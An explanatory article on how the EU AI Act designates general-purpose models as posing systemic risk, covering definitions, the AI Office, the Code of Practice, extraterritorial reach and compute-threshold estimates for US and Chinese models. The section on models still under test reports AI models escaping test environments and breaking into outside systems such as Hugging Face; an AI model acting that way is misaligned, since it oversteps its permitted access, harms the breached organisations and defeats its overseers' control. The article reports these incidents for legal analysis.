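# How the EU designates US and Chinese AI models as posing systemic risk

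## The EU's category of general-purpose models with systemic risk

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Much of it deals with particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications. One chapter covers the large models that AI products run on, and it creates a category for the most capable of them called general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. A company with a model in this category has to test it, manage its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties and can also put a model in the category by its own decision.

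The AI Act covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is located (Article 2, reproduced as amended in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A provider is the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. EU officials therefore decide whether a model built in San Francisco or Hangzhou is dangerous enough for special duties. A government body in the company's own country may have tested the same model and reached a different conclusion. How much weight EU officials should give that conclusion depends first on what the systemic-risk category is and who has authority over it.

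### Three definitions

The category rests on three terms from the European Commission's *Article 3* page, which carries the Act's definitions.

A general-purpose AI model is one that shows significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into many different products. For example, the language model behind a chatbot can also write code, translate contracts and summarise medical papers, and other firms build it into their own software. A model that only detects tumours in scans would not qualify, nor would one that its developer uses purely for research or prototyping before release.

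The systemic-risk category applies to the model inside a chatbot, not to the chatbot itself, which is an AI system. The European Commission explains in its answers to common questions that a model needs further components, such as a user interface, before it becomes an AI system.

High-impact capabilities are those that equal or surpass the recorded abilities of the leading general-purpose models. Suppose the best models on record can find and exploit unknown software flaws without human help. A new model that does this equally well has a high-impact capability. On a literal reading, a model that only matches the leaders of two years ago does not, because the threshold rises as the leading models improve. The definition also depends on someone having measured what those models can do. This can be difficult because, according to the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, the full range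 of a model's capabilities may become clear only after release.

Systemic risk is a risk specific to those high-impact capabilities. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale across the value chain, meaning from the model into the products that other companies build on it. For example, a model might be able to talk an untrained person through making a biological weapon. Weaker models could not do this, the harm to public health would be enormous, and every product built on the model might give the same help. A model that sometimes gets a train timetable wrong does not pose a systemic risk by that error alone, because much weaker models make the same mistake.

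The Act distinguishes "systemic risk" from "high-risk", its label for AI used in certain sensitive settings. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples of high-risk AI, including software that sorts CVs or decides who gets a loan. Even a fairly crude program can be high-risk if a bank uses it to reject loan applicants. Systemic risk depends on how capable a model is and how far its effects reach, regardless of how any one customer uses it.

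The European Commission's *Article 51* page lists two routes by which a model can enter the category. The first is having high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes once training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic). The second is a decision by the Commission that the model has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. Classification is the legal status that results from either route, and designation is the Commission's decision about a particular model.

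### Who decides

The Commission and national authorities share enforcement of the Act as a whole, which Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, calls a hybrid model. For general-purpose models, however, the Commission has exclusive powers and must entrust the work to the AI Office, according to the text on activeMind.legal's *Article 88* page. National authorities may ask the Commission to use those powers when they need its help. An American or Chinese developer therefore answers to one supervisor for its model, instead of potentially twenty-seven national ones.

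The AI Office is a department of the Commission and has no separate legal existence. Under Article 3, every mention of the AI Office in the Act means the Commission. In practice, the Office's staff read the documents, talk to the companies and examine the models, while the Commission makes formal decisions such as designations.

The Office may not have enough staff for this. In July 2025, the independent experts who had led the drafting of the EU's safety guidance for such models called for the AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. Their statement, which accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, praised the existing staff but said there were "not many" of them. Lawmakers have since added a sentence to the Act that the Office is to have adequate resources, but they gave no figure.

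A scientific panel of independent experts advises the Office but does not classify models itself. It can also send a qualified alert, a reasoned warning about a model, which may lead to a designation or an evaluation. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026, two months before the Commission's enforcement powers began. According to the Commission, members serve renewable 24-month terms, and no more than three may be nationals of the same country. The list includes two Americans and one Chinese national. Members sit in a personal capacity and do not represent governments.

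The EU treaties let a company, wherever it is based, go to the Court of Justice of the European Union to challenge a Commission decision addressed to it. The case goes first to the General Court, the lower of the institution's two courts in Luxembourg. The judges review whether the decision was lawful, but they do not test the model again.

Other governments have their own testing bodies, which are not part of the EU's structure. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, evaluates advanced models and works with developers through voluntary agreements. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests such models but has no regulation to enforce. In China, several organisations share the work. Some of them belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of universities and state-backed research institutes that presents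 itself abroad as the country's counterpart to such bodies.

### What the status requires

Classification does not ban a model or keep it off the market. It adds duties to those that every provider of a general-purpose model already has, such as keeping technical documentation, having a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data. The additional duties are on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page. The provider must:

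- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harm;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources;
- track and document serious incidents, and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, together with possible remedies;
- give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate protection against cyberattack.

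The duty to assess risks covers those from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. A foreign company must therefore assess risks from work done in laboratories outside the EU, some of it long before release. The Commission must keep what it learns confidential, including trade secrets.

Article 3 also defines "serious incident", though it frames the term around AI systems. The term covers a malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 55 does not define words like "adequate" and "state of the art", so a company reading that article alone would not learn how much testing is enough.

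### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice exists largely to fill that gap. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* dates its publication by the Commission to 10 July 2025. Independent experts drafted it over nine months, with comments from companies and civil society. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models. The third chapter, on safety and security, is only for providers of models with systemic risk, which the drafters assumed would be about 5 to 15 companies.

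Signing the Code is voluntary. Until a harmonised standard exists (a European technical standard written at the Commission's request), a provider may rely on the Code to show that it meets the Article 55 duties. A provider that doesn't sign has the same duties and must show the Commission by other adequate means that it meets them. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) states that codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity", so the Commission can still find that a signatory has broken the law. Complying with a harmonised standard would give a provider that presumption, to the extent that the standard covers those duties.

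Under the safety chapter, a company first writes a framework that describes how it manages systemic risk. For each model, it then identifies the risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the steps. It must complete this process at least once before the model reaches the market and report to the AI Office on what it did. The company has considerable discretion because it sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, but it must justify them. It must also describe in the framework whether input from outside actors, including governments, affects its decision to proceed, and by what process. A company could therefore legitimately consider its home government's test results long before EU officials have to assess them.

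Every signatory has to consider four specified systemic risks, whatever others it finds:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks: the model makes such attacks or accidents easier to bring about, or worse.
- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- Cyber offence: the model enables large and sophisticated cyberattacks, for instance by finding vulnerabilities and writing the code to exploit them.
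- Harmful manipulation: someone uses the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

The Code is also more concrete than the Act on security. Its glossary describes one kind of attacker as a group roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on a single operation. This gives security teams a more specific threat to plan for than the Act's requirement of "adequate" protection.

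### The timetable

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission had no power to enforce them until 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were already on the market before August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a publication of the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The drafters of the safety chapter named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of models in the category. All three were on the EU market by July 2025, so they fall under the later deadline.

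The Digital Omnibus on AI, the amending regulation of July 2026, has caused some confusion about dates. Parliament and the Council postponed the main rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were running late. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The dates for general-purpose models did not change. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, and the Commission's powers over general-purpose models began six days later, as planned.

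Those powers range from demanding information to imposing fines and, at the most severe, removing a model from the EU market. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes "technical compliance dialogues", the Commission's regular discussions with companies about their safety practices, as its first tool of choice. The Commission has so far presented the formal powers as a reserve for cases that these discussions do not settle, and it reports that most of the relevant providers have signed the Code. The AI Office nonetheless sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the powers took effect, according to the lawyer Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

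## When the Act applies to developers outside the EU

Under Article 2(1)(a), the AI Act applies to developers that place a model on the EU market, wherever they have their headquarters. A laboratory in California with no European office can therefore have duties under the Act, while a laboratory in Paris would generally have none for a model it supplied only to customers in Brazil.

Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time. Making it available means supplying it for distribution or use there in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply these definitions to practical cases. The guidelines do not bind providers, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement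 on them, so a company that relies on a different reading will probably have to defend it in court.

### How a model reaches the EU market

Many developers sell access to their models through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the developer's own servers. The Commission treats a model as placed on the EU market once it is first made available there through an API, even if the servers are in Virginia or Beijing. The same applies to access through a cloud computing service.

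A company also places its model on the market when it builds the model into its own chatbot and offers the chatbot in the EU through a website or an app store. A Chinese company that sells no API access in Europe but has a free app in European app stores is therefore the provider of the underlying model.

Other developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own computers without the developer's knowledge. Uploading weights to a public repository for download in the EU counts as placing the model on the market. The provider is the company that developed and uploaded the model, not the owner of the repository. If a consortium developed the model, the provider is usually the consortium's coordinator.

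Giving away a model's weights can still count as a commercial activity. The guidelines refer to the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) explains that the handbook treats supply as commercial when it happens in a business-related context. Even a non-profit can meet that test, depending on factors such as how regularly it supplies products. An AI company that gives away weights to attract customers for its other services would struggle to show that the release is non-commercial, though a university group that posts one model would have a better argument.

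### Models inside other companies' products

A developer may never deal with European users because another company builds its model into a product. If the developer supplies the model to that company on the EU market, the developer is responsible as the provider of the model, and its customer may be responsible as the provider of the finished AI system.

Suppose a Chinese developer licenses its model to a Korean phone maker, in Korea, and the phones later go on sale in Germany. The Commission considers the model placed on the EU market once the phones are placed there, and the Chinese developer is its provider, even though it did nothing in Europe. Otherwise a company could avoid the Act by handing over its models outside the EU.

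The developer can avoid this result by ruling out distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including use in products intended for the EU. If the phone maker uses the model in such products anyway, it becomes the model's provider. A written licence term would presumably be clear enough, but simply not advertising in Europe probably would not be.

The exclusion moves the duties to a company that may struggle to meet them. A phone maker probably could not document a training run it did not carry out, or assess the risks of a model whose construction it knows little about. If the model has systemic-risk status, the phone maker would also take on the Article 55 duties. In practice, it would have to get the developer's cooperation or choose another model.

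### Companies that modify a model

Companies often take an existing model and train it further, for instance on legal documents or in another language. The Commission treats such a company as a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

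A German company might download a model that a Chinese developer trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and train it further. The company does not become a provider of the model if it uses 2 × 10^24 FLOP for the further training, but it probably does if it uses more than 10^25 FLOP.

If the German company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk this is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the 10^25 at which the law presumes high-impact capabilities. A company that used 5 × 10^24 FLOP on the model in this example would then become a provider only because the Chinese developer had kept its training figure secret.

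The Commission chose a relative test because training on the same amount of new data takes more computation in a large model than in a small one. In 2025 it thought that few modifications would meet the test, but that the number might grow. Who counts as the modifier may depend on who controls the weights. A customer who adjusts a model through the developer's API usually doesn't hold the weights, so the developer could remain responsible for the result.

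For an ordinary model, the new provider has duties only for its own changes. It must document them and cover the data it added in its copyright policy and training summary. If the original model has systemic risk status, the modified version does too, and the new provider has the full set of duties. According to the Commission, this is because the original developer could not reasonably foresee how such heavy retraining would change the risks.

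### The authorised representative

Article 54 requires a provider from outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the Union, in writing, before it places a general-purpose model on the market. This applies both to an American company with a paid API and to a non-EU company that becomes a provider by modifying someone else's model.

The representative checks that the provider has prepared the technical documentation and met its other duties. It keeps a copy of the documentation for ten years after the model reaches the market and gives the AI Office information on request. The Office can contact the representative as well as the provider, or instead of it. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules, it must end the arrangement and tell the Office why.

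The Office thus has someone in the EU who must answer its letters and who has the relevant documents, but this gives it little leverage over an uncooperative company abroad. The provider still bears the duties and is the one subject to the Act's fines for general-purpose models, not its representative.

### Open-source models and the loss of their exemptions

Providers of some open-source models are exempt from two documentation duties and don't have to appoint a representative. EU lawmakers made these exemptions because open models can help research and the economy, and because publishing a model already makes it fairly transparent. But publication doesn't reveal what data the model was trained on, so these providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

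The conditions are stricter than the everyday meaning of "open source". The developer must publish the weights together with information on the model's architecture and use. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. Licences that allow only research use, or that require a separate agreement above a certain number of users, do not qualify. The developer also may not charge for the model, and the Commission interprets charging broadly. A developer that offers the model only on its own website counts as charging if the site carries paid advertisements, even if access is free. The developer may sell optional support as long as the model is fully usable without it.

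All three exemptions end when a model has systemic-risk status.

| Duty | Open-source model without systemic risk | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Exempt | Applies |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | Exempt | Applies |
| Authorised representative for a non-EU provider | Exempt | Applies |
| Copyright policy | Applies | Applies |
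| Public summary of training data | Applies | Applies |
| Article 55 duties on testing, risk, incidents and security | Does not apply | Applies |

A developer in Hangzhou might only publish weights, uploading each model to a public repository under a permissive licence. It has no API or app, and no staff or paying customers in Europe. While its models stay outside the systemic-risk category, the Act requires only a copyright policy and a training summary for each model. The developer can prepare both in Hangzhou without contacting EU officials.

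A non-EU developer whose model has systemic-risk status needs a representative in the EU, two sets of documentation and a working risk-management system. A developer that expects to cross the computing threshold can prepare these before release, but one whose model the Commission designates later has the new duties from the moment it learns of the decision, when thousands of people may already have the weights. Article 54 requires developers to appoint the representative before placing the model on the market. If the model is already on the market, the developer presumably has to appoint one promptly.

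Some of the Article 55 duties are also hard to apply to downloadable weights. A company with an API can watch for misuse, block customers and add filters quickly. The Hangzhou developer can do none of this for copies on other people's machines, and may learn of a serious incident only from the news. It therefore has to do nearly all of its useful safety work before publication, including deciding whether to publish, and protecting the weights from theft makes sense only until then.

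The developer could instead write a licence that excludes the EU. It would normally lose the open-source exemptions by doing so, because the licence would no longer let everyone use the model, but those exemptions do not apply to models with systemic risk anyway. It is less certain that a licence term is enough to take the model off the EU market while Europeans can still download the files, because the Commission's guidance on exclusion deals with models inside other companies' products. If it is enough, European companies that put the model into their own products would become its providers and take on a provider's duties.

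### Models still under test

It is much less clear whether the Act covers a model that its developer has not released. The question became a practical one in summer 2026, when three American companies reported that models being tested had reached outside systems. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had gained access to three outside organisations, according to The Next Web's *EU readies OpenAI and Anthropic probes over agent hacks, Bloomberg reports* (2026). Google said in September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test, according to Soares's *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026).

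The Act's text gives the companies a strong defence. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and Article 2(8) separately excludes research, testing and development before that point. Barry Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, said in Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that "the AI Act very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity." Scannell thinks lawmakers never foresaw agents escaping during tests, and that it would be hard to argue that an escape puts an agent into service.

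Article 2(8) has an exception for testing in real-world conditions, but this is unlikely to help the Commission much. The Act uses that phrase for trials in which a company deliberately tests an AI system outside the laboratory. None of the three companies has described its incident as such a trial.

Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary whose title means roughly "When unreleased AI models come into the law's view", reaches a similar reading. It combines the definition of a general-purpose model with those of a provider and of placing on the market, which both depend on supply in the EU. It describes the model in the Hugging Face incident as an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The commentary describes this as a structural gap, because lawmakers had finished products in mind, while a model still in development may already be able to do serious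 damage.

The best opposing legal argument concerns models that a company uses internally. Pistillo starts with the Act's coverage of AI systems that a provider puts into service, including for its own use in the EU. AI companies usually connect their models to tools and data, which turns the models into AI systems. Under Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a model that a company builds into its own system counts as placed on the market once the company puts that system into service. An unreleased model that engineers in a Dublin office use every day could therefore come under the Act.

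Pistillo adds that otherwise the Act would, oddly, cover a company's modest internal software but not the powerful general-purpose models it keeps to itself. Even so, Pistillo regards the question as open. The same recital exempts purely internal uses that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights, and a recital cannot override an article.

The argument is also weaker for these incidents than it first appears because, as Pistillo accepts, Article 2(8) arguably excludes testing before internal use begins. The argument therefore depends largely on whether the company's staff in the EU were already working with the model when the test went wrong, which differs from case to case. If engineers in San Francisco were testing a model that no one else had used, the argument probably fails.

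Article 2(6) also excludes models developed and used solely for scientific research. Pistillo reads this exclusion narrowly because Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at products. The Act defines neither term, so Pistillo borrows from EU chemicals law, where scientific research takes place on a small scale and under controlled conditions. By that comparison, deliberately training a small model to misbehave in order to study it would qualify, but improving the training of a commercial model would not. A company whose test ended on someone else's servers would have trouble showing that conditions were controlled. However, chemicals law is only an analogy, and its small-scale criterion fits poorly with some very large projects that are plainly scientific.

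The Commission relies instead on the life cycle of a model, which in its view begins with the large training run that gives the model its general abilities. It told Soares that the duties to assess and mitigate systemic risk apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Article 55 supports this to some extent, since it expressly mentions risks from development. If a company later sells the tested model in the EU, the Commission can argue that poor containment during testing was already a failure to manage the model's risks.

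This is harder to apply to a model that never reaches the market. The Commission treats everything that a provider develops from one large training run as the same model, which may help. Huxiu points out that companies almost always build leading models by upgrading existing ones. If OpenAI's research model came from the same training run as a model already on sale in Europe, the Commission could treat the two as one and apply the duties to both. That would be a very broad reading of the guidelines, and a court might well apply the plain exclusion in Article 2(8) instead.

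Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports another argument, which an unnamed Commission official made to Euronews. "We won't enforce in the testing phase," the official said, but the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. According to Euronews, the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory, and the OpenAI incident did affect customers in the EU. The argument is sensible as policy, because an intrusion harms its victims whether or not the model was on sale, but it is the weakest of the arguments as a reading of the Act. Placing a model on the market requires someone to supply it, and OpenAI did not supply its model to Hugging Face by failing to contain it.

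According to Soares, the Commission has nonetheless acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a report required under the Act about an incident in May, when models left their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. This is consistent with the guidelines, which require providers to report serious cyberattacks related to a model.

Outside the Commission, opinions differ. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, believes the AI Office has the powers it needs but lacks political backing and resources. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, sees no consensus, because the Act is product law and its main concepts depend on a product having entered the market. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin suggests checking whether the companies kept their promises under the Code of Practice.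 OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, agreeing to reassess risks after serious incidents. Checking compliance with the code may be more practical for models that later go on sale, but a voluntary code cannot extend the Act to models it doesn't cover.

Some American states have been clearer. Pistillo notes that California's SB 53 requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. The Chinese commentary on Huxiu predicts that other countries' laws will move in the same direction and advises Chinese developers to build compliance into training and testing now instead of waiting for a regulator to ask.

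On 4 December 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which is closer to the life-cycle argument than to the virus comparison. A Commission spokesperson said that the Commission had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies, according to The Next Web.

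## Classification by training compute and the duty to notify

Under Article 51(1)(a), a model with high-impact capabilities is classified as posing systemic risk without any decision by the Commission. The Act leaves the choice of benchmarks for measuring those capabilities to later Commission rules. For now, classification rests mainly on Article 51(2), which presumes that a model has such capabilities if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The amended text of 27 July 2026 on the European Commission's website still has that figure.

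A model trained with less computation than the threshold may still match the most capable models, and on the wording of Article 51 it then already has systemic-risk status. But under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, until there are rules on benchmarks, a provider has to report a model only if it crosses the threshold or results from heavy retraining of a model with high-impact capabilities. In practice, a capable model below the threshold will probably be treated as posing systemic risk only if the Commission designates it.

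### Counting the computation

Engineers usually estimate the training compute of a language model with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of words that the model learns from. For each token, training uses about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to correct the model, which gives the factor of 6.

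The word "active" matters because many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, a design called mixture of experts. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) both count only active parameters. The Commission's guidelines give the formula with total parameters, but only for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. For other models, a provider can count the operations it actually performs, which also means including only active parameters.

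Whether developers count all of a model's parameters or only the active ones can decide whether its estimated training compute exceeds the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V4-Pro model on 33 trillion tokens. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active. Counting all of them gives 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP, about 32 times the threshold, while counting only the active ones gives 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just below it.

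Two older models are easier to place:

- DeepSeek-V3 had 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold.
- Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was a dense model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens. It comes to about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the threshold.

These sums cover only the main training run, but the threshold applies to cumulative compute. Under the European Commission's general rule, providers count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions.

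| Computation used for | Counts towards the threshold? |
|---|---|
| The main training run and later fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating synthetic training data that is not public | Yes, including data the company discards |
| Training other models whose weights go into this one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | No |
| Training a larger model that this one learns to imitate | No |
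| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |
| Experiments that only teach the engineers something | No |

If a company uses a model to generate 100 private samples of synthetic training data and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. It must also count every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision, so using the less demanding low-precision arithmetic common in recent models doesn't reduce the total.

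A provider can instead calculate compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds of use, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they reach. Ten thousand Nvidia H100 chips running at half their peak speed would cross the threshold in about 23 days. This method is less reliable for outsiders, who rarely know the share. The *Beam Model Technical Report* reports a share of 21% during steady pre-training, so someone who assumed 50% would have estimated more than twice the true figure.

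### Notifying the Commission

Under the rules on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most, after its model meets the condition or it becomes known that the model will. The provider will usually know before the model meets the condition, because developers set aside chips and money long before a large training run.

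The European Commission expects providers to estimate a model's total training compute before training begins. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the two-week notification period starts at that point, so a provider may have to notify the Commission before it has trained the model. If the estimate is lower, the provider must keep checking the total during training and after release, because later fine-tuning adds to it.

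The notification must give the estimated compute to two significant figures and explain how the provider calculated it. The Commission accepts an estimate that the provider believes to be accurate within 30%. Companies that have signed the Code of Practice must also confirm their safety framework within four weeks of notifying, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market.

A laboratory training a model only for Chinese customers presumably does not have to notify, because the guidelines refer to companies that train a model intending to place it on the EU market. A laboratory that plans to publish the weights worldwide would have to notify.

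The duty to notify began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission expected companies that were already training models for later release in the EU to notify it within two weeks of that date. A company gains little by failing to notify. If the Commission finds out, it can designate the model on its own initiative and fine the company, and the systemic-risk duties apply from the moment the model met the condition. Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets.

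### Arguing that a model is an exception

With its notification, a provider may argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The more promising argument is that the model is not among the most advanced, because under the Act's definition a model without high-impact capabilities cannot pose systemic risk, however much computation its training used.

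A company that claims its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the compute threshold has to prove it. The European Commission asks for benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is not finished, and strongly advises adding details of the model's design, data and expected use of tools. The company could also attach test results from an institute in its home country. Its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption of systemic risk into question, and the Commission will consider how far the model exceeds the threshold. A company whose model used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP therefore starts with a stronger case than one whose model used 10^26.

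A provider may also concede that its model has high-impact capabilities but deny that they create systemic risk. This argument is much harder to make because the Commission will not accept safeguards, such as a model's refusal to discuss nerve agents, as a reason to avoid classification. The Commission's position is sensible, since a company could otherwise escape classification because of its safeguards and then have no duty under Article 55 to maintain them.

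Video generators are plausible candidates for an exception. The research group Epoch AI thinks training OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3 probably took more than 10^25 FLOP. A model that only makes videos cannot write code to attack a power grid, but convincing fake videos could help someone manipulate large numbers of people, which is one of the four risks the Code requires signatories to consider. An exception is therefore far from certain.

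Before rejecting a company's arguments, the Commission must send it a draft decision, hear its response and give it access to the file. The final decision must include reasons. The systemic-risk duties continue while the Commission considers the arguments, and Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission to answer.

If the Commission accepts the company's arguments, the duties end when it informs the company, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. The company must notify again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model later. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the model has had systemic-risk status since it crossed the threshold.

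The procedure works less well for older models as the required level of capability rises. Under Article 52, a provider presents its arguments with its notification, and later reassessment is available only for models that the Commission has designated under the Act's separate criteria. The article has no express provision for removing the classification from a model that was at the frontier when its developer notified the Commission but has since fallen far behind.

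### Where US and Chinese models fall

Epoch AI has identified 33 models, released or announced by about mid-2025, that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. They come from 12 developers, seven of them American and three Chinese. The table combines some of Epoch AI's estimates with figures for DeepSeek's models calculated using the formula.

| Model | Developer's country | Estimated training FLOP | Position |
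|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 (xAI) | United States | 4.6 × 10^26 | Above |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | United States | 1.5 × 10^26 | Above |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | United States | 6.4 × 10^25 | Above |
| GLM-4-Plus (Zhipu) | China | 3.6 × 10^25 | Above |
| Doubao-pro (ByteDance) | China | 2.5 × 10^25 | Above |
| Pangu Ultra (Huawei) | China | 1.1 × 10^25 | Slightly above |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | China | 9.7 × 10^24 before later training | Too close to call |
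| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | China | 2.2–4.3 × 10^24 | Below |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | China | 2.5 × 10^24 | Below |

Some of these figures are much more reliable than others. The estimates for Doubao-pro and Pangu Ultra are based on the size of the model and its training data, while Epoch AI labels its figure for Claude Opus 4 speculative. For several models whose developers disclosed too little, Epoch AI estimated training compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known training compute, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. One of them, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, wrongly placing it above the threshold. Epoch AI could not confidently place another 22 models above or below the threshold.

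The newest flagship models of the large US companies are almost certainly above the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had computing power equal to 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, and that one million would be enough for dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once. Training GPT-4 took roughly twice the threshold compute. Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5, which would put GPT-6 at more than six times the threshold.

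DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a harder case because it needs only 3% more computation to reach 10^25 FLOP, and the formula leaves out some of the computation for attention, the mechanism that relates the tokens in a text to one another. The omitted part made up about 2% of total computation in the *Beam Model Technical Report*. If the share were similar for V4-Pro, its main training run would come to 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

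DeepSeek then trained the model further. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the company trained separate specialists in fields such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate them. The Commission's exception for larger models that another model imitates covers any such "parent" model, so DeepSeek could probably exclude the compute used to train the specialists, but it would have to count the compute used to train the final model. Training on about a trillion more tokens would put V4-Pro over the threshold, even without counting the attention computation.

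### How well the threshold works

The threshold can miss capable models because developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same compute. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash took less than half the training compute of V4-Pro, yet *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that its base version has comparable knowledge, reasoning and coding abilities. The finished model matches leading closed models on standard tests of multi-step computer work, but trails them on scientific tasks that need expert knowledge, which matters for risks such as biological weapons. It is therefore a strong example of efficient training, but weaker evidence that the law has missed a model with systemic risk.

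A model can also perform better by using more compute when it answers, which does not count as training. The main training run for DeepSeek-V4-Flash used only a quarter of the threshold compute. At its highest setting, the model reasons about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, according to *DeepSeek-V4*.

Distillation, which means training one model to imitate another, widens the gap because the Commission's rules count the compute used to generate the training text but not the compute used to train the model that generated it. Suppose a company trains a model with 30 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP. A much stronger model with 200 billion active parameters privately generated one trillion of those tokens. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this adds 4 × 10^23 FLOP. The total is 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a third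 of the threshold, even if training the stronger model took 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

This exception is practical because a company that imitates a competitor's model usually does not know how much computation went into it. But the exception also means that some of the most effective ways of making a small model capable add very little to the total.

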